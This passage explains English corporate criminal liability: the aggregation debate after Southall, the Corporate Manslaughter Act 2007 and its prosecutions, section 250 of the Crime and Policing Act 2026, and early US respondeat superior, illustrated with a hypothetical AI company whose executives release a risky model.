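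Prosecutors argued that a safe operator would not have let a train travel at that speed with both systems off and one man in the cab. They said they did not need to find a guilty director, because the operator, Great Western Trains, itself owed its passengers a safe system. In June 1999 Mr Justice Scott Baker ruled that the law did not allow a prosecution on this basis. The company then pleaded guilty to a health and safety offence, which does not require a guilty individual, and was fined £1.5 million for what the judge called "a serious fault of senior management". *Charges are dropped over train deaths* (Lashmar and Finn, 1999) reports that bereaved relatives and survivors called for a clearer law on corporate killing.

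The Attorney General referred two points of law to the Court of Appeal, which settled them in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000). The court rejected Scott Baker's ruling that gross negligence manslaughter required proof of a guilty mind. A jury could convict without any evidence of what the defendant was thinking, although it might more readily find negligence gross if the defendant had known of the danger. The court agreed with him that a company could be guilty only if an identified individual was guilty of the same crime.

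Those two answers are hard to reconcile. Courts had adopted the identification doctrine largely because companies have no minds, but the judges had just held that this crime needed no proof of a state of mind. Richard Lissack, who argued the Attorney General's case and would later defend Barclays, asked why courts should then still have to look for a person who embodied the company. He argued that negligence is a failure to meet a standard, and that a company can fail to meet one by running a dangerous system. As a fallback, he suggested that a jury could add together minor management failures until they amounted to gross negligence.

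The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. It held that the identification doctrine determines whose acts, as well as whose thoughts, count as the company's, so the doctrine applied even when state of mind was not in issue. It also held that aggregation had no "proper role to play", citing Bingham's remarks in *Spooner*. The judges added that even if they had been in doubt, they would have left the change to Parliament, which had had a draft Bill from the Law Commission for almost four years.

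The judges were right that a company can act only through people, but that doesn't explain why one person must have committed the entire crime. At Southall, one person might have allowed trains to run with the warning system off while another decided to put only one man in the cab, without either decision being grossly negligent on its own. The judges' argument for leaving the change to Parliament is more persuasive, because it would have affected every employer in the country.

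### Can innocent people add up to a guilty company?

The case against aggregation is strongest for crimes that require awareness. Calling the example company reckless in Version C would mean that it saw the danger and went ahead, but none of the three teams had connected the facts. Some American courts have added up what employees know, but having all the facts is not the same as deciding to run a risk.

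Aggregation also gives no clear answer when people disagree. If one director thinks indicator lights are essential and another honestly thinks them pointless, a court would have to choose which belief was the company's. The Law Commission thought such problems might have no solution.

The objection is much weaker for negligence, because nobody needs to have foreseen anything and small lapses can combine into a very dangerous way of working. Each person involved in running the Herald could think that someone else would notice an open door. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, told the Law Commission that deaths rarely result from one person's negligence alone and generally follow from a failure in the systems meant to control risk.

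Refusing to consider a company's conduct as a whole also rewards bad organisation. The Herald Families Association, which represented relatives of the dead, pointed out that a board could build an "impenetrable defence" by making none of its members responsible for safety. No controlling mind could then have failed in that duty, because none of them had it. Slapper adds that Dutch law already allowed courts to combine the partial faults of several people, and that England could do the same without changing much of the rest of its law.

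The Law Commission accepted much of this criticism but still rejected aggregation, because it thought that adding together individuals' faults was the wrong way to describe what had gone wrong. A prosecutor can often establish with confidence what a company did or failed to do without investigating what each senior officer knew. For example, Townsend sent ferries to sea without a reliable way of checking that their doors were shut. A prosecutor can prove that from the standing orders and the ships, whereas aggregation would still require an inquiry into each officer's conduct and state of mind. The Commission cited the legal scholar Eric Colvin, who argued that courts should ask whether responsibility "inheres in the organization itself", and that aggregation becomes a "weak conceptual tool" once they do.

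That reply seems right to me for negligence, and it answers the complaint that several careful people cannot make one guilty person, because it no longer depends on adding individuals' conduct together. But proof that a company was badly organised shows that it fell below a standard, not that it knew about the danger. The Commission more or less conceded this. It thought it much easier to say that a company had failed to meet a standard than that it had held a particular state of mind, and it left crimes of conscious risk-taking to the identification doctrine.

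Its proposed offence, corporate killing, therefore did not require awareness of the risk, or even that the risk be obvious. The prosecution would have to prove that a failure in the way the company managed or organised its activities had caused the death, and that this failure fell far below what could reasonably be expected. A company would not be guilty merely because its lorry driver killed someone by driving dangerously. It might be guilty if the driver was exhausted because the company demanded excessive hours or had no adequate system for noticing that she was working them.

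The Commission also answered the argument that had helped the ferry company most, that its practice was normal in the industry. It said a jury could consider normal practice, but that a common practice could still fall far below what was reasonable. Applying its test to the Herald, it thought a jury could probably have convicted the company for failing to devise a safe system, even though the immediate cause was the conduct of the assistant bosun, the chief officer or both. Parliament did not legislate until 2007, when it also centred the offence on how an organisation managed its activities.

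## The Corporate Manslaughter Act 2007 in three cases

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* came into force on 6 April 2008, 21 years after the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized. It created an offence of causing death through grossly bad management, called corporate manslaughter in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and corporate homicide in Scotland. A prosecutor no longer has to find one senior person who is guilty of the whole crime. According to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2007) to the Act, liability depends on gross negligence in how the organisation runs its activities.

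### What a prosecutor must prove

An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes someone's death and is a gross breach of a relevant duty of care it owed to that person. The part played by its senior management must also be a substantial element in the breach. The Act applies to companies wherever they are incorporated, and to police forces, many government departments, NHS trusts and partnerships that employ people.

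The duty of care comes from the civil law of negligence. An employer owes one to its workers, an occupier to people on its premises, and a business to people it could foreseeably hurt through the goods or services it supplies. Since 2011 the Act has also covered duties to prisoners and detained patients in Great Britain. The judge decides whether the duty existed. Certain public decisions, such as how to share out public money, fall outside the Act, but a private company making a commercial product has no such exemption. In the example, the people who died were the hospitals' patients and had never dealt with the AI company, so its lawyers would probably argue that it owed them no duty.

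The breach must have caused the death. It need not be the main cause, but it must have made more than a minimal contribution, according to *Corporate Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. When the breach is a failure to act, the prosecution must show that the victim would have survived if the organisation had acted, or at least would not have died at that time or in those circumstances.

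A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". Judges often add the language of the older common-law offence and ask jurors whether the conduct was "truly, exceptionally bad".

"Senior management" in the Act covers anyone, including people below the board, with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, a substantial part of the organisation. The Law Commission later used the same broad meaning in its options. The guidance gives the example of a regional manager whose region is a substantial part of the business. Barclays' chief executive and finance director would clearly have counted.

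Senior managers' failings must have contributed more than trivially to a state of affairs that was gross as a whole, but they don't have to be gross themselves. The guidance says that prosecutors can add together the failings of several people, which the courts had refused to do after the ferry disaster and the Southall rail crash. But it also says that a one-off failure by senior management may not be enough, because the Act is about how they manage. A company that made a single bad decision to release a product might rely on that. The prosecution would answer that the decision came out of a process, and would argue that the process itself was at fault.

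### How jurors use a warning

Section 8 lists factors for jurors to consider when deciding whether a breach was gross. They must ask whether the organisation broke health and safety law and, if so, how serious the failure was and how much risk of death it posed. They may also consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that were likely to have encouraged the failure or made people tolerate it. The ferry managers' jokes about indicator lights are an example of such an attitude.

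Jurors may also consider official safety guidance, issued by an authority that enforces safety law. A company's own safety policy is not official guidance, but section 8 lets jurors weigh anything else they think relevant. The prosecutors' guidance mentions near misses, cost-cutting and breaches of the organisation's own written procedures. If an AI company published a promise to test its models and then skipped the tests, prosecutors could therefore use the promise as evidence against it.

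The Act does not require proof of anyone's state of mind. According to the guidance, a corporation "does not have the capacity to foresee risk", so prosecutors need not prove that the risk of death was serious and obvious, or that any individual was reckless. They may still use such evidence. Jurors can consider whether people in the organisation saw the risk or should have, and reckless conduct by senior managers would be strong evidence of a gross breach.

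A warning is therefore evidence of how badly the organisation fell short, much as the instructors' letter was against OLL. A company also can't protect itself by never asking about the danger, because jurors may decide that it should have asked.

### Limits and penalties

The Act applies only if the victim suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom, or in a few other places such as a British-registered ship. It doesn't matter where the managers made their mistakes. According to the prosecutors' guidance, for example, the Act does not cover a holiday company whose bad management in Britain leads to a customer's death abroad. A foreign company whose product kills someone in Britain can be guilty. In the AI company's case, the Act would therefore apply to the deaths in Britain, even if the company made every decision in California, but not to the deaths in America.

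In England and Wales, any prosecution under the Act, including a private one brought by a bereaved family, needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. Any Crown Prosecutor may give that consent on the Director's behalf.

The main penalty is an unlimited fine. A sentencing guideline that took effect in February 2016 gives a range of £180,000 to £20 million, depending largely on the organisation's size. A court can also make a remedial order, which requires the organisation to put right what went wrong, or a publicity order, which requires it to advertise its conviction, the details of the offence and the size of the fine. Disobeying either order is a separate crime.

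Section 18 prevents prosecutors from charging an individual with helping or encouraging corporate manslaughter. They can still charge a manager with gross negligence manslaughter in his own right, or charge a director under safety law if his consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's safety offence. Section 20 abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies, so prosecutors can't fall back on the old offence and look for a directing mind. Whether they can now charge companies with other kinds of manslaughter depends on the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

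### CAV Aerospace and the stacks of metal

Paul Bowers, 47, worked in a hangar at Cambridge Airport, where a subsidiary of CAV Aerospace milled metal into parts for Airbus aircraft. On 26 January 2013 he was walking along a designated safe walkway when a stack of metal fell and crushed him.

Prosecutors told the Old Bailey that the hangar held far too much metal, so workers had to stack it too high and in the wrong places. According to HuffPost UK's *'Repeated Warnings' Before Death*, which reported the opening of the trial, the managers on site had no power to fix this. The parent company, based in Consett, County Durham, decided how much metal to buy and when, and whether to pay for more storage.

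Prosecutors said the parent's senior managers had received clear and repeated warnings for years and had rejected some of the most obvious solutions because of the cost. Corporate Crime Reporter's *UK Aerospace Firm Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter In Crush Death of Worker* adds that the company had been warned of "potentially disastrous consequences" if nothing significant changed. A safety inspector quoted by the Wisbech Standard said that an independent consultant had recommended a new stacking system and less stock, but the board had not acted on this advice or on requests from local managers.

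The jury convicted CAV Aerospace in July 2015 after an eight-week trial. The judge fined it £600,000 for corporate manslaughter, imposed a concurrent fine of £400,000 for a health and safety offence, and ordered it to pay £125,000 in costs. The law firm Mills & Reeve thought it unusual that the authorities had pursued the parent company when the accident happened at the subsidiary.

That choice made sense because the people who knew most about the stacks had no control over the money, which was spent by people in Consett. Under the old rule, each director might have pointed to colleagues who shared control of the budget, but the Act let jurors consider how the senior team as a whole had handled purchasing and storage.

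On these facts, the old offence might also have worked if the evidence had shown that one director personally refused the money. CAV is still the closest precedent for Version A of the example, in which the chief executive read the forecast and released the model anyway. In both cases, the people with the power to prevent the deaths had been told that people might die. But the danger in the hangar was visible and got worse over years, and the remedy was familiar to anyone who runs a warehouse. Jurors would find it harder to decide what could reasonably be expected of a company facing a 2 per cent forecast about a new kind of software.

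### The North East London trust

Warnings help the prosecution less when the dispute is about the cause of death. In July 2015 Alice, a 22-year-old patient, took her own life at Goodmayes Hospital in Ilford, where North East London NHS Foundation Trust was detaining her for treatment. *R v Benjamin Aninakwa and NE London NHS Foundation Trust* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), the judge's sentencing remarks, describes what had happened on the ward before her death.

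Between mid-February and early June the ward's notes recorded 18 attempts by Alice to harm herself with the same kind of everyday item. At least half the time she had taken it from a communal toilet. The trust had kept such items out of patients' private bathrooms since the ward opened in 2011, which persuaded the judge that the trust understood the danger. Because every patient had a private bathroom, staff could have locked the communal toilet with some inconvenience.

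The trust had plenty of warning. Alice's doctor had raised concerns, her parents had written to the hospital, and three formal incident reports had described the problem. A day after a very serious incident in February, the trust began a review of how its wards managed these items. The review did not cover whether patients had used them to harm themselves, and nothing more was heard of it after 13 March.

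Prosecutors charged the trust with corporate manslaughter and, as an alternative, with a safety offence of exposing patients to risk. They charged the ward manager, Benjamin Aninakwa, with gross negligence manslaughter and with failing to take reasonable care. According to BBC News' *Hospital and manager guilty over patient death*, it was only the second time an NHS trust had faced a corporate manslaughter charge. The trial ran from October 2024 to June 2025, and the jury deliberated for 24 days, equalling the British record. It acquitted both defendants of manslaughter and convicted each of the safety offence.

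The defence had asked the judge to stop the manslaughter case mainly on the ground of causation. The pathologist had misunderstood how a nurse found Alice. When he returned to the witness box, he still believed that the item from the toilet had played more than a minimal part in her death, but he agreed that he could not exclude a realistic possibility that something else, which she had brought from her own room, had killed her on its own. If so, a locked toilet might not have saved her.

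The judge let the charge go to the jury, and said afterwards that whether causation explained the acquittals could "only be a matter of conjecture". He thought it very likely that the item had contributed to Alice's death, but he could not be sure. Jurors may have had other doubts. The judge accepted that she had improved so much by July that staff no longer needed to restrict her access, and there was no national policy on the subject. Some jurors may also have thought that senior management played too small a part in a problem on one ward.

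The safety offence avoided most of these difficulties. It punishes an organisation for creating a risk, so the prosecution did not have to prove that the risk killed anyone or that senior managers had contributed to it. The burden is also on the defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The judge who sentenced the trust found that it had actual knowledge of Alice's attempts and had ignored concerns raised by its own staff. He started from £850,000, halfway between the guideline figures for medium and high culpability. He cut the fine by about a third, to £565,000, because the trust was short of money and had patients to look after. The trust also had to pay £200,000 towards the prosecution's costs. The judge said that a manslaughter conviction would have involved "an entirely different order of magnitude".

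Aninakwa received a suspended six-month prison sentence and 300 hours of unpaid work. The judge found that he had either foreseen the danger or been so negligent about informing himself that it amounted to wilful blindness. The U.S. Supreme Court used that term more strictly in the deep-fryer case, where it required deliberate steps to avoid the truth. The judge's finding helped set Aninakwa's level of culpability for sentencing, but the offence itself did not require knowledge.

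### The Countess of Chester investigation

In a closely watched investigation under the Act, senior doctors had warned about a colleague. Lucy Letby, a nurse on the neonatal unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital, is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others between June 2015 and June 2016. According to Personnel Today, evidence at her trial showed that clinicians had raised safety concerns about the unit for two years before anyone listened.

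Cheshire police announced a corporate manslaughter investigation at the Countess of Chester Hospital in October 2023. The hospital's *Statement in response to launch of Cheshire Police corporate manslaughter investigation* (2023) said that the investigation would cover senior leadership and decision-making. The police later widened it to include gross negligence manslaughter by individuals, and in June 2025 they arrested three former members of the hospital's senior leadership team. Storey's *Hospital boss in Lucy Letby investigation re-arrested* reported that one former manager, believed to be among the three, was arrested again in April 2026 on suspicion of perverting the course of justice. All were released on bail. Police said then that both parts of the investigation were continuing without a set timescale, and by early December 2026 no charges had followed.

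A public inquiry chaired by Lady Justice Thirlwall, a Court of Appeal judge, reported on 15 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, the inquiry found that senior managers failed to act on credible and repeated concerns from consultant paediatricians, and that the managers' concern for the hospital's reputation contributed to a long delay before anyone called the police, in May 2017. It also found that the hospital did not enter the problem in its risk register until July 2016, a year after it had become apparent, and then scored the risk to its reputation above the risk to patients. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, adds that the inquiry criticised the chief executive, the medical director and the nursing director for being unwilling to take the consultants seriously.

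These are not findings of criminal guilt, and a jury would have to hear the evidence for itself. But the risk register would help the prosecution at any trial, because it suggests the kind of attitude that section 8 allows jurors to consider.

The inquiry also criticised the hospital because its board did not routinely receive information about babies' deaths. A board's ignorance can protect the organisation under the identification doctrine, but under the 2007 Act it can be part of the offence, since a hospital whose directors don't hear about such deaths may be badly managed. The same applies to Version B of the example, where the head of safety cut the warning from the summary, and to Version D, where the leaders had arranged not to receive such reports.

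Witnesses told the inquiry that people could not contemplate a colleague harming babies on purpose. In a prosecution for recklessness, an executive who sincerely found the idea unthinkable would have a defence. Under the Act, a jury could accept that he was sincere and still decide that a competent hospital would have investigated. Thirlwall's standard was that "once suspicion of harm is reported in good faith, managers and leaders must act", even if they are not yet convinced.

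Causation would again be hard to prove. Prosecutors would have to identify the date by which a reasonable hospital would have acted, then show for each baby that acting by then would have prevented the death. According to LBC's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being probed by Met Police*, the inquiry found that earlier action could have saved three babies from death or harm, far fewer than the total number of victims. The defence might also argue that a murderer's own choice caused the deaths, though prosecutors could reply that the consultants had described this very danger.

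The discussion so far assumes that Letby is guilty, as did the inquiry, according to The Irish Times' *Lucy Letby report* (2026). She has always maintained her innocence. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is reviewing her convictions and has had the Metropolitan Police look into one aspect of her application. An international panel of doctors argues on her behalf that poor medical care and natural causes explain the babies' collapses. If the courts quashed the convictions, the case against managers for failing to stop a murderer would fail too, although poor care might support a different charge against the hospital.

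### Convictions, fines and the criticism about small firms

In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical became the first company convicted under the Act. HRreview's *Third company convicted of Corporate Manslaughter* reports that Cotswold was fined £385,000 and that JMW Farms, a Northern Irish farming company, was fined £187,500 the following year.

By April 2017 there had been 25 convictions, 16 of them on guilty pleas, according to Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases*. Every convicted company except CAV Aerospace was medium-sized or smaller. The university suggests that companies probably pleaded guilty in the hope of getting a lower fine or having charges against individuals dropped. A director or manager was also convicted of gross negligence manslaughter in only two of the 25 cases.

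After that, convictions slowed. The law firm Kingsley Napley, writing after January 2022, counted fewer than 30 convictions and fewer than 40 prosecutions since 2008. If its conviction count is comparable with the earlier one, at most four companies were convicted in almost five years. The firm also says that every conviction between 2018 and 2021 came from a guilty plea.

The criticism that the Act mostly catches small firms is therefore accurate as a description, and chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. If only a quarter of the deaths serious enough to prosecute happened in large organisations, and prosecutors and juries treated all organisations alike, about six of the 25 convictions should have been of large ones. The chance of seeing one or none would be about 0.7 per cent.

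The cause of the pattern is less clear. Large organisations may manage safety better, so that fewer of their failures are gross. The senior management test may also favour them, as the Law Commission expected such tests to do. However, the prosecutors' guidance steers some corporate manslaughter charges away from the smallest companies. Where one person more or less is the business, it suggests charging that person with manslaughter and the company with a safety offence.

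The availability of the safety offence probably matters more than critics allow. It is easier to prove, and it can lead to a large fine for a large defendant. The North East London trust's fine for a safety offence, even after the reduction, came close to CAV's for manslaughter, though the 2016 guideline had raised fines in between. A prosecutor considering a large organisation has to decide whether the word "manslaughter" justifies a trial lasting several months and a greater risk of losing, and the victims' families may well think it does.

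The contested case of Deco-Pak shows that a jury can convict a company under the Act without agreeing that its owner is guilty. The company had disabled or bypassed a production line's safety systems within weeks of installing the line, and a worker died on it. The Crown Prosecution Service said that people had repeatedly told senior management about this and its likely consequences. In January 2022 a jury convicted the company of corporate manslaughter but could not agree on a verdict for its owner, Michael Hall. Under the old rule, used to convict OLL Ltd through Peter Kite, the jury would have had great trouble convicting Deco-Pak.

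Prosecutors are still using the Act. In October 2026 they charged a care home company and a charitable trust over the deaths of two people whose boat capsized on a Devon reservoir, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Care home and charitable trust charged following deaths of wheelchair-bound residents*. On 1 December they charged two companies over the collapse of a boiler house at Didcot power station, which killed four demolition workers. Neither case has gone to trial yet.

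The Crown Prosecution Service's *Two companies and five people charged in connection with Didcot Power Station* records that the Didcot collapse happened in February 2016, more than ten years before the charges. In the North East London case, Aninakwa was charged more than eight years after Alice's death, which the judge called an "unconscionable delay". By the time of a trial after such a delay, witnesses may have forgotten what they were told and how they understood it.

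## Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026: a senior manager's crime is the company's crime

The 2007 Act applies only when somebody dies. To convict a company of any other crime that requires a guilty mind, prosecutors generally still had to find a guilty person among the few who counted as its directing mind. Parliament relaxed that rule for economic crimes in 2023 and for all crimes in 2026.

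Since 29 June 2026, section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made a company or partnership guilty of any UK offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the "actual or apparent scope" of their authority.

### From economic crime to every crime

The rule first appeared in section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which took effect on 26 December 2023. It covered listed economic crimes, including bribery, fraud and money laundering. Its definition of a senior manager came from the 2007 Act, as RPC's *Expansion of corporate criminal liability for all crimes committed by senior managers* points out.

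The government soon proposed extending the rule to all crimes through its *Criminal Justice Bill*, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for the 2024 election. The next government revived the idea. Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) quotes that government's statement to the Commons in April 2025 that the doctrine "was never intended as an economic crime-only regime". According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the clause went through Parliament quietly and unchanged. Section 250 repealed the 2023 rule, but that rule still governs what managers did between 26 December 2023 and 28 June 2026.

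### Who counts as a senior manager

As under the 2007 Act, a person counts as a senior manager if they play a significant role in running a substantial part of the organisation, or in deciding how to run it. Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), a note by a set of barristers, reports that under the government's explanatory notes the test is the person's real influence. Job title, pay and even employment status are not decisive, and the notes give senior compliance and human resources roles as examples of those that can qualify.

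This is a much larger group than the directing mind in *Nattrass*. Mr Clement, who managed one Tesco shop, would probably fall outside it, but the regional director above him might well be included. The Barclays executives would count too, because a significant role is enough, even without complete autonomy over the deal.

The Act does not say how to measure a "substantial part". A team of 20 researchers may be a tiny share of an AI company's staff and still build the only product the company sells. At a discussion hosted by Red Lion Chambers, Victoria Fitzpatrick of the Serious Fraud Office and the barrister Tom Forster both accepted that proving these elements would not be simple. Prosecutors will probably have to read about as many documents to identify a senior manager as they once did to identify a directing mind.

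### Actual or apparent authority

According to the explanatory notes, a senior manager's crime counts as the company's if the act was of a type that the manager was authorised to do, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do. The manager does not need permission to commit the crime itself. A chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances acts within the scope of the job, because making statements about the finances is part of it.

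The phrase comes from the law of agency, which decides when a company has to honour a deal made by its representative. Horder (2025) repeats an example of Lord Denning's in *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, a critique of the draft clause. A board forbids its managing director to order goods worth more than £500 without approval. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can still enforce a larger order, because managing directors usually have the power to place one. Horder asks what an outsider's reasonable expectations have to do with whether a company has committed a crime.

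The test borrowed for section 250 closes a gap. Barclays escaped prosecution because its board and a committee had reserved the final decision for themselves. A company would find it harder to rely on such an internal limit under section 250, because a chief executive who releases a product without the board's approval is still doing what chief executives ordinarily do.

Horder thinks the guidance leaves open what happens when a manager defies a direct order or abuses a position for private ends. In his example, a doctor who manages a private clinic sexually assaults patients during examinations. A court would have to decide whether the assaults were a type of examination, which the doctor had authority to carry out, or a separate kind of act done under cover of one. The Law Commission had suggested dropping the authority requirement and asking instead whether the senior manager engaged in,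 authorised or permitted the conduct.

### Crimes committed abroad

An organisation is not liable under section 250 if all of the conduct that makes up the offence happened outside the United Kingdom and the organisation would not have committed the offence had the conduct been its own.

The second condition makes the exclusion narrow. English courts can try British citizens for manslaughter committed abroad, because of their nationality. If a British manager of an American company killed someone in California, the exclusion would protect the company, which has no such link to Britain. But a company based in Britain that pays a bribe overseas commits an offence under British law, so it cannot use the exclusion, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains.

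Suppose the example company's leaders made every decision in California and the failure killed patients in London. The company could argue that all of the conduct took place in the United States. It would also have to show that it would not have committed an English offence by doing the same things itself, which would be difficult if the offence covers harm in England.

### No defence of good procedures

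A company charged with failing to prevent bribery, fraud or the facilitation of tax evasion by its staff has a defence if its preventive procedures were good enough. Section 250 has no such defence and, unlike American law, doesn't require the manager to have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May points out that a company could in theory be guilty of fraud because a senior manager stole its money.

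Horder finds this unfair. He would prefer a general offence of failing to prevent crime, with a defence based on the company's prevention procedures, and would convict a company over a deliberate crime only if the criminal meant to benefit it. The argument for section 250 is that it treats the senior manager as the company, and an individual can't defend a fraud by proving that he took care to avoid committing one. Horder's objection is strong where the manager was robbing the company or assaulting a patient, but it matters much less where a manager risks other people's lives to launch the company's product.

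The statute provides no defence, so companies depend on prosecutors' discretion. Prosecutors must decide whether a case is in the public interest, and they can take account of a good compliance programme or of a manager who hid the crime from colleagues. For economic crimes such as bribery or fraud, they can also offer a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge while the company pays a penalty and reforms itself. Parliament did not extend these agreements to all the offences section 250 covers, so for most other offences a prosecutor must either prosecute or drop the case.

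### One person must still commit the whole crime

Section 250 widens the group of people whose crimes count as the company's, but it does not change the definitions of the crimes. Reed Smith (2026) explains that the prosecution must prove that the individual manager committed the offence, including any intention, knowledge or recklessness the offence requires. The Act requires only that the manager "commits" the offence, so the company can apparently be guilty even if the manager has not been convicted.

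The section does not allow a court to combine several managers' states of mind, so the rule against aggregation still applies. The old identification doctrine also remains alongside the new rule, although Red Lion Chambers thinks prosecutors will have little reason to use it.

### Reckless crimes now within reach

A&O Shearman's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that a senior manager who sees a risk and goes ahead can now make the company guilty of a reckless offence. Two such offences, neither of which was on the 2023 list, matter particularly to companies whose products could cause a disaster.

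Public nuisance is an offence in England and Wales under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022. In the form that matters here, the prosecution must prove that:

- the defendant did something, or failed to do something that the law required;
- this caused serious harm to the public or a section of the public, or created a risk of it;
- the defendant intended that result or was reckless about it.

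Serious harm includes death, injury, disease and damage to property. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence for an individual is ten years in prison, and a court can fine a company.

Creating the risk is enough, so the offence can be complete before anybody is hurt. In the example, a chief executive who had read the forecast and unreasonably released the model would have committed it on the day of release, and the prosecution would not have to prove what caused any particular patient's death. The section sets no minimum probability, so the company could not simply argue that 2 per cent was too low. Its better argument would be that releasing a lawful and useful product was a reasonable excuse. Prosecutors have mostly used the offence against disruptive protesters, and a court might hesitate to apply it to dangerous products in general, though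 the wording is wide enough to allow it.

Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2015, is harder to fit to a product release. It applies to someone who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised. The act must cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, and the person must intend such damage or be reckless about it. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of health services. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the most serious cases, including when the act causes loss of life or a significant risk of it.

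A defendant who was reckless about the damage but thought the act was authorised does not commit the offence. Hospitals that chose to install the example company's model agreed to run it on their computers, so the offence would probably not apply there. It would fit better if a senior manager knowingly let an AI system break into other people's networks, aware that it might disable something vital. The section covers causing an act as well as doing it, so the manager would not need to carry out the break-in personally.

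### Has section 250 brought back gross negligence manslaughter?

A chief executive can commit gross negligence manslaughter, but section 20 of the 2007 Act abolished that offence "in its application to corporations". Lawyers now have to work out whether, under section 250, a company can again be guilty of it when a senior manager commits it.

Several law firms, including Reed Smith, Travers Smith and Kingsley Napley, think the wording of section 250 means that when a senior manager commits an offence, the company also commits it. Travers Smith adds that prosecutors in a manslaughter case would no longer have to show that the company's management arrangements were grossly deficient. After two workers at Greenfeeds drowned in a tanker of pig feed, a jury in 2022 convicted a senior manager of gross negligence manslaughter and the company of corporate manslaughter. On the firms' reading, proof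 of the manager's guilt could now be enough to convict such a company, if she met the statutory definition of a senior manager and was acting within her authority.

Horder saw the same possibility in the draft and thought it was a mistake. He imagines a well-run ferry company whose senior manager, drunk and tired, presses the wrong button for the bow doors and falls asleep. The ferry capsizes. The 2007 Act would probably not make the company guilty, because the way senior management ran its activities did not cause the disaster. Section 250 would make it guilty, but not if a junior manager had made the same error. Horder called for an amendment, but Parliament did not make one.

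The main argument against the firms' briefings is section 20, which they don't deal with. Section 250 lists the provisions it repeals, all in the 2023 Act, and section 20 is not among them. Courts are slow to conclude that Parliament has undone an earlier law without mentioning it. Reviving the old offence would also let prosecutors avoid the limits that Parliament attached to corporate manslaughter, such as the need for the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent and the exemptions for certain public decisions. St Paul's Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability After the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the new rule as covering offences "capable of being committed by a corporate body". If that is right, the rule does not cover gross negligence manslaughter. Nor does it cover bigamy, which Horder gives as an example of the absurd results of reading the rule literally, since a company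 cannot marry.

But section 250 contains no such limit. It includes the test of whether the organisation could have committed the offence itself only in the exclusion for conduct abroad, which suggests that Parliament did not mean the test to apply elsewhere. The two Acts are also compatible if section 20 removed companies' common law liability and section 250 created a new statutory liability. The wording slightly favours the law firms, but the history favours their opponents, so the Court of Appeal will probably have to settle the point.

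The dispute matters less if the manager saw the danger, because section 20 mentions only manslaughter by gross negligence, and English courts also recognise manslaughter by recklessness. Prosecutors seldom charge recklessness separately, because gross negligence is usually easier to prove. On one reading of the leading case, *R v Lidar* (1999), the killer must have thought death or serious injury highly probable, and a 2 per cent forecast would fall far short of that. A company could also point to the official note on section 20, which says that corporate manslaughter prosecutions "will in future fall under this legislation".

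This obstacle does not exist in Scotland, because section 20 did not change the offence of culpable homicide. Burness Paull's *UK corporate criminal liability extended* (2026) concludes that if a senior manager's wilful recklessness causes a death, prosecutors could charge both the manager and the organisation with culpable homicide.

### Prosecutions so far

On 20 July 2026 Osborne Clarke reported that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 rule, then about two and a half years old. Section 250 covers only conduct since 29 June 2026, and Kingsley Napley's review of workplace death cases, published on 26 August, mentions no charge under section 250. Serious corporate investigations often take years, so an early trial is unlikely.

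Red Lion Chambers expects prosecutors to be cautious, partly because they remember the acquittals of the Barclays executives, and thinks they may test the rule on medium-sized companies first. France's experience suggests that convictions could still rise after a slow start. France extended corporate liability to all crimes in 2004, and Horder reports that French criminal records show 200 convictions of companies in 2000 and 5,000 in 2015. Other changes in French enforcement may explain some of that increase, and French law covers only crimes committed on the company's behalf.

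## Boeing and the 737 MAX: how US law makes any employee's crime the company's

Section 250 makes a British company guilty when a senior manager commits a crime. Under American federal law, a company is guilty too when any employee commits a federal crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), comes from the civil law on compensation.

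The prosecution of Boeing over its 737 MAX airliner shows the reach and limits of the rule. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The government charged Boeing over what two of its pilots hid from a regulator, but never charged it with killing anyone.

### Secret refunds on sugar

In 1903 the New York Central and Hudson River Railroad was carrying sugar from New York to Cleveland and Detroit for the American Sugar Refining Company. Railroads had to charge every customer the published rate, but the company's traffic managers agreed to refund part of it to the refiner. A trial court fined the railroad $18,000 for each of six offences, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1909.

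The railroad argued that the fines would fall on innocent shareholders, much as Lord Justice Davis would say in the *Barclays* case a century later. The Court rejected this argument. Companies already paid compensation for what their agents did within their authority, and the justices saw no good reason not to charge them with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents" too (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, 2013). They thought many offences would otherwise go unpunished. They accepted that there are some crimes a company cannot commit, but did not say which.

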